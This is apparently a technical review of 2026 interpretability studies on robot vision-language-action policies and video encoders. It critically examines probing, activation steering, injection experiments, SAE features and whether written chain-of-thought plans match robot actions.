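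Li also tested 20 new tasks that combined the start of one familiar task with the end of another, such as picking up cream cheese and putting it on a cabinet. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the text latents of the two familiar tasks, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during the episode, the edit adds

$$(1 - 2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2)$$

to the activations. This is a difference-of-means steering vector whose strength goes from 1 to −1, so it first favours the first task and then the second. Success rose from 9 to 83 percent. Giving π0 the first task's instruction and switching to the second partway through reached 69 percent, so most of the improvement was available without touching the activations. The edit also needed a sensible instruction to work with, because its success rate fell to 25 percent when the instruction was blank.

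Li's results also show why the words inside a VLA can mislead. Projecting text latents from early layers onto the vocabulary produced mostly gibberish, with an occasional "black" or "stove", yet π0 could often complete the task when given this text as its prompt. Familiar words didn't always have their ordinary meaning either. For the four VLAs tested, "cream cheese" had come to mean a place instead of an object. When Li moved the target objects in one set of tasks, all four sent the arm to the old location and picked up whatever was there.

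## How video encoders represent motion and physics, 2026

People can see at a glance whether a stack of dishes is about to topple. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that the mind makes such judgments by running a rough simulation of the scene, much like the physics engine in a video game. A physics engine keeps a short list of variables for each object, such as its position and velocity, and uses the same list for every question. The rival view is that people rely on separate rules of thumb, such as expecting dropped objects to fall straight down. Some researchers now combine the two views. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) found that simulation matched people's judgments in simple scenes, but a linear rule matched them better when the simulation would have taken too long.

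Researchers can study this question more directly in a video encoder because they can inspect and edit its activations. If the encoder works like a physics engine, it should store motion in a few variables and reuse them across tasks. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for such variables in three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. They concluded that the encoders' representations of physics are distributed and differ between tasks. Their evidence for separate representations is fairly good, but their evidence that direction of motion takes up dozens of dimensions is weaker because it depends on how they counted dimensions. Their steering experiment didn't test what the models predict.

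### Possible and impossible videos

The IntPhys benchmark contains pairs of simulated videos that are identical until something impossible happens in one of them, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. Joseph and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to identify the impossible videos from the average of all the token activations.

In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the probe's accuracy stayed near chance (50 percent) in the early layers. It rose to 85–95 percent about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle third and then fell towards the output. The paper calls the layers where accuracy rises the Physics Emergence Zone. The largest VideoMAE-v2 had a similar rise, but the smaller versions didn't show it reliably. Probes for detecting shuffled frames improved at about the same depth, but probes for counting objects, classifying photographs and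 classifying actions didn't follow this pattern.

It may not be where the information first appears, though. In another test, they trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on each layer's activations and used its error in predicting the next frame to detect impossible events. Activations from the middle layers worked best, but even those from the first layer worked well, probably because the predictor did the missing computation itself.

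The scores may also overestimate how much physics these encoders have learned. *What, Where, and How* trained linear probes on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with more varied scenes, and they performed near chance at every depth of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The same kind of probe identified camera movements such as pans and tilts with an average AUROC above 90. The original IntPhys videos may contain simpler cues, or a linear probe on averaged activations may be too weak for IntPhys 2. Other physical properties may be easier to find. *IMPULSE* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2's features encode elasticity and friction when the video shows the object moving.

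### Speed early, direction later

To find out which quantities the encoders represent, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 short clips of a ball crossing a frictionless floor, seen from above. The clips covered every combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. In another 280 clips, a constant force accelerated the ball from rest.

Probes could predict speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could predict direction reliably only from the Physics Emergence Zone onwards. The researchers took the early acceleration result as a sign that the network doesn't need to compute velocity first. Their data can't really show this, because every accelerating ball starts at rest and every clip has the same length. A ball that accelerates twice as hard therefore also moves twice as fast at every moment, so a probe could predict acceleration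 from speed alone.

They explain more convincingly why direction comes later. In V-JEPA 2 Large, early layers already contain clues about direction, but these are scattered across patches and tied to particular places in the frame. Between layers 7 and 8 of 24, probes suddenly became able to predict direction from individual patches, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. Something similar happens in the primate visual cortex, where early areas detect motion at particular places and later areas combine these signals. The spread across patches is another reason why editing only the tokens covering the ball is unreliable.

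In CLEVRER, a dataset of simulated scenes with several moving objects, direction became easier to predict at the same depth, but the probes were much less accurate than for the single ball.

### Counting the dimensions of an angle

The direction probes predicted the sine and cosine of the angle rather than the angle itself, because angles wrap around at 360°. Movements at 1° and 359° have almost the same direction, but the two numbers are 358 apart and average to 180°, the opposite direction. As (cosine, sine) pairs, the movements become (0.9998, 0.0175) and (0.9998, −0.0175), which average to (0.9998, 0), a direction of 0°.

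Joseph and colleagues used the same pair to describe individual neurons in the MLP layers. For each neuron, they fitted its activation $y$ to the direction of motion $\theta$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta.$$

If $\beta_{\cos}$ is 3 and $\beta_{\sin}$ is 4, the neuron is most active for movement at about 53°, and its activation varies by 5 either side of its average. At layer 8, the neurons' preferred directions covered the whole circle, forming a ring. Neuroscientists call this a population code, because many neurons with overlapping preferences jointly represent the direction. The preferred directions showed no such organisation at the first layer.

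A ring needs only two dimensions, but editing those two barely changed the motion direction that probes decoded. To estimate how many dimensions were involved, the researchers trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used, trained another probe on the remaining activations, and repeated this until the probes failed. By this count, motion direction took 40–50 dimensions in the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output, while telling possible from impossible videos took about 20.

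These numbers depend on when the researcher decides that a probe has failed. The paper's appendix uses more than one cut-off and lists 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8. The method can also count too many dimensions whatever the cut-off. Suppose an activation has two numbers,

$$(s + n,\; n),$$

where $s$ is the quantity of interest and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first and gets exactly $s$. Removing that probe's direction leaves

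$$(s/2 + n,\; s/2 + n),$$

from which a second probe can still partly predict $s$. The method therefore counts two dimensions, although setting the first number to zero would have removed $s$ completely. So the 40–50 dimensions tell us how many different probes the researchers could train, and the information itself may occupy fewer.

### Does plausibility depend on direction?

In a physics engine, the variable for an object's direction would also help determine whether its path is possible. Joseph and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse by comparing the directions that the two kinds of probe relied on. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ hold the directions for two tasks, at right angles to one another within each set, the share of $B$ that lies inside $A$ is

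$$\frac{\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2}{\dim(B)}.$$

For random sets of directions, the expected overlap is the number of dimensions in $A$ divided by the total number. At layer 8, the set for motion direction has 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, so chance overlap is 13.3 percent. Its measured overlap with the set for plausibility was 12.9 percent. The angle between the two sets averaged about 69°, which is less than 90° only because the set for motion direction is so large. Speed overlapped with plausibility by less than 3 percent, which is also what chance would give.

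This does not rule out reuse, although they say it does. A physics engine could use an object's velocity to predict its position, compare that with its actual position, and store the result as a separate variable. The velocity and the result would then be orthogonal even though one was computed from the other.

Their attention experiment is better evidence. Attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer, and for each token, a head gives every other token a weight. In the Physics Emergence Zone, some heads give most of their weight to tokens nearby in space and time (one time step is two frames). The researchers set the weights for nearby tokens to zero in those layers and measured how well probes then did on three tasks.

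| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Accuracy on photographs hardly changed in most conditions, so the edits didn't simply break the network. The researchers conclude that direction and plausibility depend on the same local attention. But the table also shows that either can still be predicted when the other is mostly lost. Blocking three time steps reduced plausibility almost to chance, while direction was still fairly easy to predict. The combined edit nearly eliminated direction but left plausibility at 61.7 percent. These results are hard to explain if the plausibility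 probe relies on the same direction variable, and they support the claim of separate representations better than the angles do.

It is less clear that *local* attention in particular matters. A clip has only eight time steps, so blocking attention to everything within three steps leaves a token in the fourth step able to attend only to the eighth. The researchers don't report blocking a similar amount of distant attention for comparison.

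### Heads that matter as a group

Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, studied local attention by removing whole heads from V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, and from three other encoders including V-JEPA 2 itself. Each encoder has 384 heads. In each trial, they replaced the outputs of a random quarter of the heads with their average values, retrained a linear classifier and measured the drop in accuracy $D$. They ran 3,000 trials and defined the importance of head $h$ as the average drop over the $N_h$ trials that included it:

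$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N_h} \sum_{n:\, h \in S_n} D(S_n),$$

where $S_n$ is the set of heads removed in trial $n$.

Removing the most important quarter of V-JEPA's attention heads lowered action-recognition accuracy by 34.3 percentage points, and removing the least important quarter raised it by 3.9. Removing the quarter with the shortest spatial range caused a larger drop of 43.6 points, even though many of those heads had ranked low individually. These local heads may be able to compensate for one another. If so, removing a random quarter of all heads would usually leave enough local ones in place, and no single one would look very important.

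Local heads can also carry information a long way by passing it between neighbours over several layers. When Yang and colleagues slightly changed one token, distant tokens in the later layers changed more with only the shorter-range half of the heads kept than with only the longer-range half.

Much of what the local heads do doesn't depend on what the video shows, so it resembles the fixed filters of a convolutional network. The researchers restored the removed heads with fixed attention weights, so each head combined its neighbours the same way for every clip. This recovered 56 percent of the loss for the most spatially local heads and 75 percent for the most temporally local ones, compared with 27 percent for the most important heads.

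The results fit the idea that video transformers compute motion from many short-range comparisons. However, removing V-JEPA's local heads also seriously hurt performance on a task that depends mostly on recognising objects, so these heads do more than process motion or physics.

### What changed after steering

Joseph and colleagues went on to steer the direction of motion at layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large. If the columns of $V$ are the directions used by their probes, the edited activation is

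$$x^* = Vc^* + (x - VV^\top x).$$

The bracketed term leaves everything outside the probes' directions unchanged, and $c^*$ is chosen so that all the probes predict the target angle. The reported error is more than 80° when steering with one probe and less than 0.5° with all of them. The average error without steering would be around 90°, so steering with a single probe had almost no effect.

In a stricter test described in the appendix, the edit was built from probes trained on 240 clips and applied to 103 other clips. A new probe trained on those 103 measured the result. With 20 steering probes, the average error relative to the target fell from 82.9° to 11.9°. With one to five, it stayed above 50°. The much smaller error of 0.5° may come from measuring the edit with the same probes that produced it, which would make a low error almost inevitable.

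In the stricter test, the researchers applied the new probe directly to the layer-8 activations they had just edited. They didn't run those activations through V-JEPA 2's predictor, so the experiment shows that the edit changed a probe's output, but not whether it would make the model predict that the ball moves the other way. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* introduces steering as a way to change a model's prediction, but its later abstract, for the ICML conference in July 2026, claims only a change in the "decoded direction".

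The experiment also doesn't show that steering the direction of motion requires dozens of dimensions. Adding a single vector, the mean activation for upward clips minus the mean for rightward clips, should move a linear probe's average output for rightward clips to about its average for upward clips. Joseph and colleagues don't report trying this. They may have needed many probe directions because each activation has 1,024 numbers and they had only a few hundred clips, so probes trained on different clips could rely on quite different directions.

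Two other studies of steering in video encoders also stopped short of the model's predictions. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* added the direction of a plausibility probe to layer 5 of a small VideoMAE, then measured the effect with the same probe. If the probe's weights are $w$ and the strength is $\alpha$, its score changes to

$$w^\top\!\left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\|w\|}\right) = w^\top h + \alpha\|w\|,$$

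so a large enough $\alpha$ is certain to make it classify every video as impossible. Edits to layers 6–11 had no effect, and the paper concludes that the relevant representation is in layer 5 or earlier. But those layers run after layer 5, so no edit to them could have changed the measurement. The probe was also almost as accurate at the first layer as at layer 5 (69.8 and 70.1 percent), without the sharp rise found in V-JEPA 2.

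*What, Where, and How* steered activations between two moments of the same clip and checked how close they stayed to those of real frames. Steering along a curve kept them closer than steering along a straight line, which is unsurprising because the researchers had fitted the curve to those same frames.

### Simpler controls in models of fluids

Joseph and colleagues contrast their result with 2025 work by McCabe and others on a transformer trained on physics simulations instead of video. According to Joseph and colleagues, editing a few dimensions of that model's activations was enough to control recognisable physical phenomena. They suggest that whether a network represents physical variables in so few dimensions depends on its training data and objective. This is plausible, but the contrast may be smaller than it looks if they overestimated how many dimensions V-JEPA 2 uses for such variables.

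Training on simulations doesn't guarantee simple controls either. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) trained small networks on simulations of a swirling two-dimensional fluid and tested edits to their activations by converting the results back into a flow. In an exploratory test, one direction in the activations predicted the balance between large and small swirls almost perfectly, but moving the activations along it didn't change the flow.

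Modgil got usable controls by redesigning the network. The new decoder could get the flow's overall strength only from a small code, and its other input carried degraded information about swirl size. A direction that controlled strength appeared in all eight trained models. One that controlled swirl size appeared in three of five new training runs, one short of the target set in advance. The networks were tiny and the flow was of a single kind, but the results show that a compact control can come from a network's design and doesn't necessarily reflect how well the network has learned physics.

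For a world model, researchers can also check whether its forecasts depend on a quantity in the right way. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, did this in a simulation where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They compared how steeply the forecast $\hat{y}$ and the true outcome $y$ change with a physical quantity $\theta$:

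$$S = \frac{\beta_{\hat{y}\mid\theta}}{\beta_{y\mid\theta}}.$$

A value of 1 means the forecast depends on the quantity as strongly as the real outcome does, and 0 means the forecast doesn't depend on it.

In one model, a linear probe could barely predict drag while the finger was touching the object ($R^2$ of 0.12, compared with 0.41 for a network trained to estimate drag from the same observations). The probe did better when the object was gliding freely, but still much worse than the trained network. Yet the model's forecasts of how far objects would glide depended on drag almost exactly as they should ($S$ = 1.04). Tan and colleagues then trained another model with extra targets that made drag almost perfectly readable during the same glides, but this model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would travel further.

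## Whether robot policies act on what they encode, 2026

Researchers can change a robot policy's instruction or its activations and watch where the arm goes to find out what the policy uses. Such experiments in 2026 found that policies encode their instructions but often act based on the scene instead. The best evidence comes from changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. The largest study, which replaced a policy's activations with recorded ones, provides weaker evidence for its main conclusion than its headline figure suggests.

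### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs and ACT in more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all simulated. They recorded a policy's activations while it did task A. They then gave it the scene and instruction for task B and overwrote its activations at every time step:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}, \qquad \ell \in \mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}.$$

Here $H_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and time step $t$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}$ is the set of overwritten layers. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 positions that represent future movements. They reasoned that a policy with a general representation of task A would adapt to the objects in scene B, while one that replays coordinates would repeat the path from task A.

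To score each step, they used cosine similarity to compare the direction of the injected policy's action with the actions from normal runs of A and B:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^B).$$

The override rate leaves out near-ties and counts how often A wins among the rest:

$$\text{OR} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big].$$

Suppose an action had only two numbers, and at one time step A's action is (1, 0), B's is (0, 1) and the injected policy's is (4, 3). The injected action has length 5, so its cosine is 4/5 = 0.8 with A and 3/5 = 0.6 with B. The cosine with A is higher by 0.2, so the step counts as an override. An injected action of (1, 1) would have a cosine of 0.71 with both, and the step would be excluded as a tie. If six of ten steps were overrides, one favored B and three were ties, the override rate would be 6/7, or 86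 percent, although the injected action was clearly closer in direction to A in only 60 percent of the steps.

| Policy | Success on task B (%) | Override rate, ties left out (%) | Override rate, ties counted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0 | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| X-VLA | 0.0 | 99.8 | 52.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 6.7 |
| SmolVLA | 0.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column is also based on the gripper's velocity instead of the action. Only 5.6 percent of GR00T's steps were ties, so most of its fall from 57.0 to 6.7 percent presumably comes from the change of measure, not from counting ties. X-VLA's 99.8 percent excludes ties, which were 60 percent of its steps. Counting them and keeping the original measure gives 39.5 percent. Only the π0.5 result is equally strong whichever way it is counted.

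Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low rate to its design, which connects the action expert to the vision-language part in alternate layers. But their edit to SmolVLA was also weaker. Because of how its code runs, they could overwrite only what each layer's MLP added to the residual stream, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged.

A control experiment injected random directions of the same size into π0.5. The arm's actions were closer to those for task A in 50 percent of 50 episodes and in 45.5 percent of 200 more, about chance. So the content of the recorded activations matters, and a large disturbance alone doesn't make the arm do task A.

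### A path tied to coordinates, or a recording

The researchers repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm, using a π0.5 model they had fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. When they injected activations from stacking blocks while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, the arm reached for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials, and in the others it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. With no injection, or with a random direction injected, the arm did the other task instead of the instructed one in one of 97 trials.

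The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert contains a "coordinate-bound motor program", a path to fixed places in the workspace, and that the vision-language part selects the path. They propose that this is why VLAs fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres.

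Injection may instead overwrite the policy's perception of the new scene, which is almost certainly what happened in π0.5. Layers 16 and 17, counting from 0, are the last two in its action expert. Only a fixed output step follows layer 17, and nothing the expert has computed from scene B reaches that step.

An appendix to the paper works out the consequence. π0.5 starts from random noise $\epsilon$ and adds a correction $v_k$ at each denoising step $k$. In the original run, the action was $a_A = \epsilon_A + \sum_k v_k^A$. Under injection the corrections are the same whatever the camera shows, so

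$$a_{\text{inj}} = \epsilon_B + \sum_k v_k^A = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A).$$

On the real arm, the researchers also reused the original noise, which makes the last term zero. In a simulated check, this reproduced the original action exactly. The arm was therefore playing back recorded commands, and sending those commands straight to the motors would also have moved it to the old position in 50 of 50 trials. Without any injection, the policy reached for the moved object.

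Their other tests don't support the conclusion either. In one, they mixed recorded and live activations. The arm followed A in 34 of 35 episodes when the mix was half recorded, and in 4 of 35 when it was a quarter recorded. But they mixed at both layers, and the second mix acted on an activation that already contained the first. The final live share was therefore roughly a quarter with the half-recorded mix and 56 percent with the quarter-recorded mix, so the arm followed whichever source had the larger share. In another test, they shuffled the time steps of the recording and the override rate was still 87 percent, so the rate can evidently be high even when the arm doesn't follow A's path in order.

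The policies' behaviour without injection is better evidence that they depend on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, where moving the objects lowered π0.5's success rate from 92–98 percent to 8–38 percent. In one of their own simulated tasks, π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one range but succeeded on 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. OpenVLA-OFT solved 23 of the 25 layouts that π0.5 failed, so nearly all of those layouts were solvable. These results show that π0.5 is brittle, but they don't identify which part of it stores the positions.

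ACT, the only policy without language, could have shown whether this is related to instructions, but the researchers ran only ten episodes, and injection left every number in ACT's output unchanged. An edit with no effect at all probably missed the computation it was meant to change, and they accept that ACT can't provide evidence on this point. The zero override rate they list for ACT therefore doesn't mean that it resists injection.

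### Instructions that don't choose the target

Replacing the instruction with empty text shows when a policy depends on it. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, this cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6 to 5.8 percent. In LIBERO-Object, where each task has its own scene, π0.5 still succeeded 31.6 percent of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 96 percent. Grant and colleagues conclude that most of these policies rely on language mainly when the scene doesn't determine the task. SmolVLA is an exception, since it never succeeded in LIBERO-Object without an instruction.

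Yet linear probes on late layers identified the type of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99 percent accuracy in all five VLAs. This is an easy test, because an empty prompt differs obviously from a full sentence.

π0.5 did a task in 96.7 percent of 30 trials when told not to do it, compared with 86.7 percent when told to do it. Adding "not" to an instruction is therefore not a reliable way to stop this robot. But the result doesn't show that π0.5 ignores instructions, since a policy that uses the verb and the object names but ignores "not" would behave the same way. Robot demonstrations come with descriptions of what the robot did, so "not" is probably rare in those descriptions.

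A fairer test gives the robot a different instruction that it could carry out. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene the same but asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The table shows how often each policy went for the requested object and how often it went for the one paired with that scene in training.

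| Setting | Policy | Requested object (%) | Usual object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

This is the clearest evidence in the field, including results from real robots, that the instruction can fail to determine which object a policy targets. The likely cause is the training data. If a scene always comes with the same target, a policy can fit the data without using the object's name. Learning to predict video didn't prevent this failure in the two world-action models.

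The policies respond to language in other ways. Replacing the object names with random nouns lowered π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object only from 98.2 to 96.6 percent, but replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered it to 64.9 percent. So π0.5 seems to rely on the instruction resembling a familiar one, even where the object name hardly matters.

Jiang and colleagues trained probes that identified the requested object almost perfectly. However, they used activations at the instruction tokens, which include the object's name, so the high accuracy is unsurprising. Probing the action expert, the part of the model that moves the arm, would better test whether the name reaches it.

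They also estimated the instruction's share of what the action expert takes in through attention. For π0.5, this was 26 to 28 percent on LIBERO and about 1.7 percent on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. But giving the model an unrelated sentence lowered RoboTwin success from 72.8 to 48.9 percent, so the instruction can have a large influence even when its share is small. The backbone may have mixed much of the instruction into the image tokens before the action expert attends to them.

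Their comparison of π0.5 and GR00T before and after fine-tuning fits the training-data explanation better. They split the instruction activations into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variance only the scene could explain:

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{scene+target}} - R^2_{\text{target}}.$$

If scene and target together explain 90 percent of the variance and the target alone explains 30, then $U_{\text{scene}}$ is 60 percent. After fine-tuning, the scene's own share had risen and the target's had fallen in all 12 components, at every layer analysed from layer 2 onwards. The paper doesn't claim that this shift causes the failures.

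The encoded goal can control the arm under some conditions. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, and π0.5 then completed the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in 12 of 150 episodes. Next, they added a single direction to the filler tokens' activations at layer 2 of the backbone. This direction was the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler. Success rose to 113 of 150, compared with 6 for a random direction and 139 for the true instruction. A pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed, so π0.5 apparently uses the instruction in its early layers. Similar edits worked in X-VLA, GR00T and SmolVLA but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

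This is much better evidence that the policy acts on what it encodes than the injection into the action expert. The edit left π0.5's image tokens unchanged, so the policy still had to locate the object. But there was no competing instruction, and LIBERO-Goal scenes have no usual target. No one has tested whether a stronger edit of this kind would send the arm to the requested object in Jiang and colleagues' scenes.

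### Features that follow events

Grant and colleagues replaced a whole layer. Jin and colleagues instead looked for individual SAE features that matter for movement, choosing candidates by when they activate during a task, without using words.

The researchers began with the gripper's path and found the smallest set of points that, when joined by straight lines, stays close to it. These points mark changes in the motion, such as a grasp or a release. They grouped similar points from many runs of the same task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time within the episode, and kept groups that appeared in at least half of the runs. They then scored each feature by how closely its activation around those moments resembled a spike, a step up or a step down. Before scoring, they subtracted the feature's average activation, so a feature that is always strongly active scores low.

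Switching off the five top-scoring features in OpenVLA's last layer, one at a time, lowered average success from 68.0 to 48.8 percent. Switching off features chosen for high average activation lowered it by only about 4 points, and switching off randomly chosen ones didn't lower it. So timing helped to find features that OpenVLA uses, although three of the five caused nearly all of the drop.

Timing made no such difference in π0.5's action expert, where switching off a top-ranked feature usually ruined the task, whatever the ranking method. Switching off random features lowered performance by only 1 to 23 points. We can learn little about any particular event from a feature whose removal breaks every task. In both policies, switching off features chosen for one task harmed other tasks about as much, so these features probably support movement in general.

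On a real robot, Jin and colleagues had π0.5 approach either red or yellow chips and varied the layout so that repeating one path wouldn't work. Suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the gripper further from the requested colour, but they didn't achieve reliable control over which colour it approached. Their method also misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

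### Policies that work like a lookup table

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that some robot policies generate hardly any new movements. They studied a diffusion policy, which generates movements by removing noise but, unlike π0.5, takes no instruction. They proposed that the policy matches the current camera image to the closest one in its training data and replays the movements that went with it.

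They trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. To measure copying, they compared each generated path with its nearest demonstration:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{generated}, \text{nearest})}{d(\text{nearest}, \text{second nearest})},$$

where $d$ is the average distance between matching points. If the generated path is 1 cm from the nearest demonstration and the two nearest demonstrations are 10 cm apart, $S$ is 0.9. A path halfway between the two would score 0.5.

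For familiar cup positions, the scores were close to 1. When the cup stood between training positions, the policy produced a path close to one of the four nearby demonstrations rather than a blend of them. Even when the input was a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced a path close to a demonstrated one.

He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table. An encoder turns the camera images and the arm's position into a short code, and the program outputs the movements stored with the nearest code in memory. On small datasets it performed as well as the diffusion policy, using 0.34 percent of the computing time and 0.85 percent of the memory. This shows that a lookup table is enough for the task, but the diffusion policy may work differently inside, since they didn't examine its activations.

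Memorisation is also to be expected with so few demonstrations. In a toy problem, the researchers trained a large diffusion network on points along the outline of a star. It reproduced its training points when it had 20 of them and learned the whole outline when it had 100,000. They think larger robot datasets may have a similar effect, so the cup results don't carry over directly to π0.5.

A policy that works as a lookup table of memorised paths still needs the camera to choose an entry. If its demonstrations cover enough positions, it can reach for an object that someone has moved, as π0.5 did on the UR10e. Success after a small move therefore doesn't rule out memorised paths. Testing a position far from every demonstration would be more informative.

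### Policies that write before they act

Some policies write a few sentences about the scene and their next move before they act, an approach called embodied chain-of-thought. This gives researchers something to read and edit, which most robot policies don't offer. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, trace the approach to Zawalski and colleagues, who found that rewriting the text from human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 percent. Among later systems, CoT-VLA instead predicts images of the future, Fast-in-Slow passes on activations, and DeepThinkVLA returns to text, which it writes before every ten steps of movement.

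The movement doesn't have to match the text. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and its physical outcome the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap". The structure of these policies allows for it. If $o$ is what the policy observes, $z$ the text and $a$ the action, then

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o).$$

The action depends on the camera image $o$ as well as the plan $z$, so the policy can write a sensible plan and then act on the image alone.

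In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. The test for faithfulness is to change the text, for example from "lane keeping" to "turn right", and see whether the car turns. Their strict definition also requires that the observation influence the action only through the text. That seems too demanding for driving, since "turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is.

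Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of the driving model Alpamayo, before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. Reinforcement learning often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. This suggests that the reasoning and the path are loosely connected, but they didn't edit the reasoning in this comparison.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, changed a driving policy's written reasoning without changing the policy's weights. They trained a separate model to predict from an unfinished passage whether the completed reasoning would be correct, and used its predictions to favour better next words. In Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9 to 90.0 percent, as judged by Claude Opus 5. On the 300 simulated drives where the unaided model had strayed furthest from the recorded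 route, the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent. Over all 888 drives it fell only from 16.2 to 15.3 percent, which could be chance. On those 300 drives, the model also wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total slowing after them nearly tripled. So the written reasoning has some effect on how this model drives.

In DeepThinkVLA, the same method raised the accuracy of statements about what the gripper was holding from 69.3 to 90.2 percent. Task success barely changed, going from 78.9 to 78.3 percent of 1,509 simulated episodes. Without the corrections, the gripper moved as stated after only 9.0 percent of statements about grasping or releasing. It moved the opposite way after 14.9 percent and stayed still after the rest. The 9.0 percent figure probably understates how well the statements and movements agree, because the gripper may already be closed, or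 the arm still on its way, when the text mentions a grasp.

A more convincing test replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning with other text or removed it. Over the same 100 episodes, the model succeeded in 86 percent with its own reasoning, 89 percent with correct reasoning, 90 percent with gibberish and 91 percent with no reasoning. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The edits changed many gripper commands, but the changes had no clear relation to the content of the new text.

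Trinh and colleagues tested the same policy on LIBERO-Goal and found a large effect. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5 |
| Objects swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5 |
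| Objects swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

With the wrong instruction in place, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved. The researchers had predicted that success would come within 15 points of normal, but it stayed 38 points below. They didn't try the wrong instruction with no reasoning, so some of the gain may come from removing misleading text.

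The two results are compatible if the reasoning text matters mainly when it gives the policy information it can't get elsewhere. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so DeepThinkVLA could do without the reasoning, whereas Trinh and colleagues removed the correct instruction in a scene with ten possible tasks. In an earlier run with the instruction intact, swapping objects in the reasoning lowered the score by 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal but only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three LIBERO suites, where more of the task can be inferred from the scene. A drop of 3 or 4 points would be hard to detect in 100 episodes.

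Policies also differ in how closely they follow their own text. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which another policy, GraspVLA, received reasoning for one task and an instruction for a different one. It completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2 percent of trials and never completed the instructed task.

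## Edits inside world models and their effect on the predicted future, 2026

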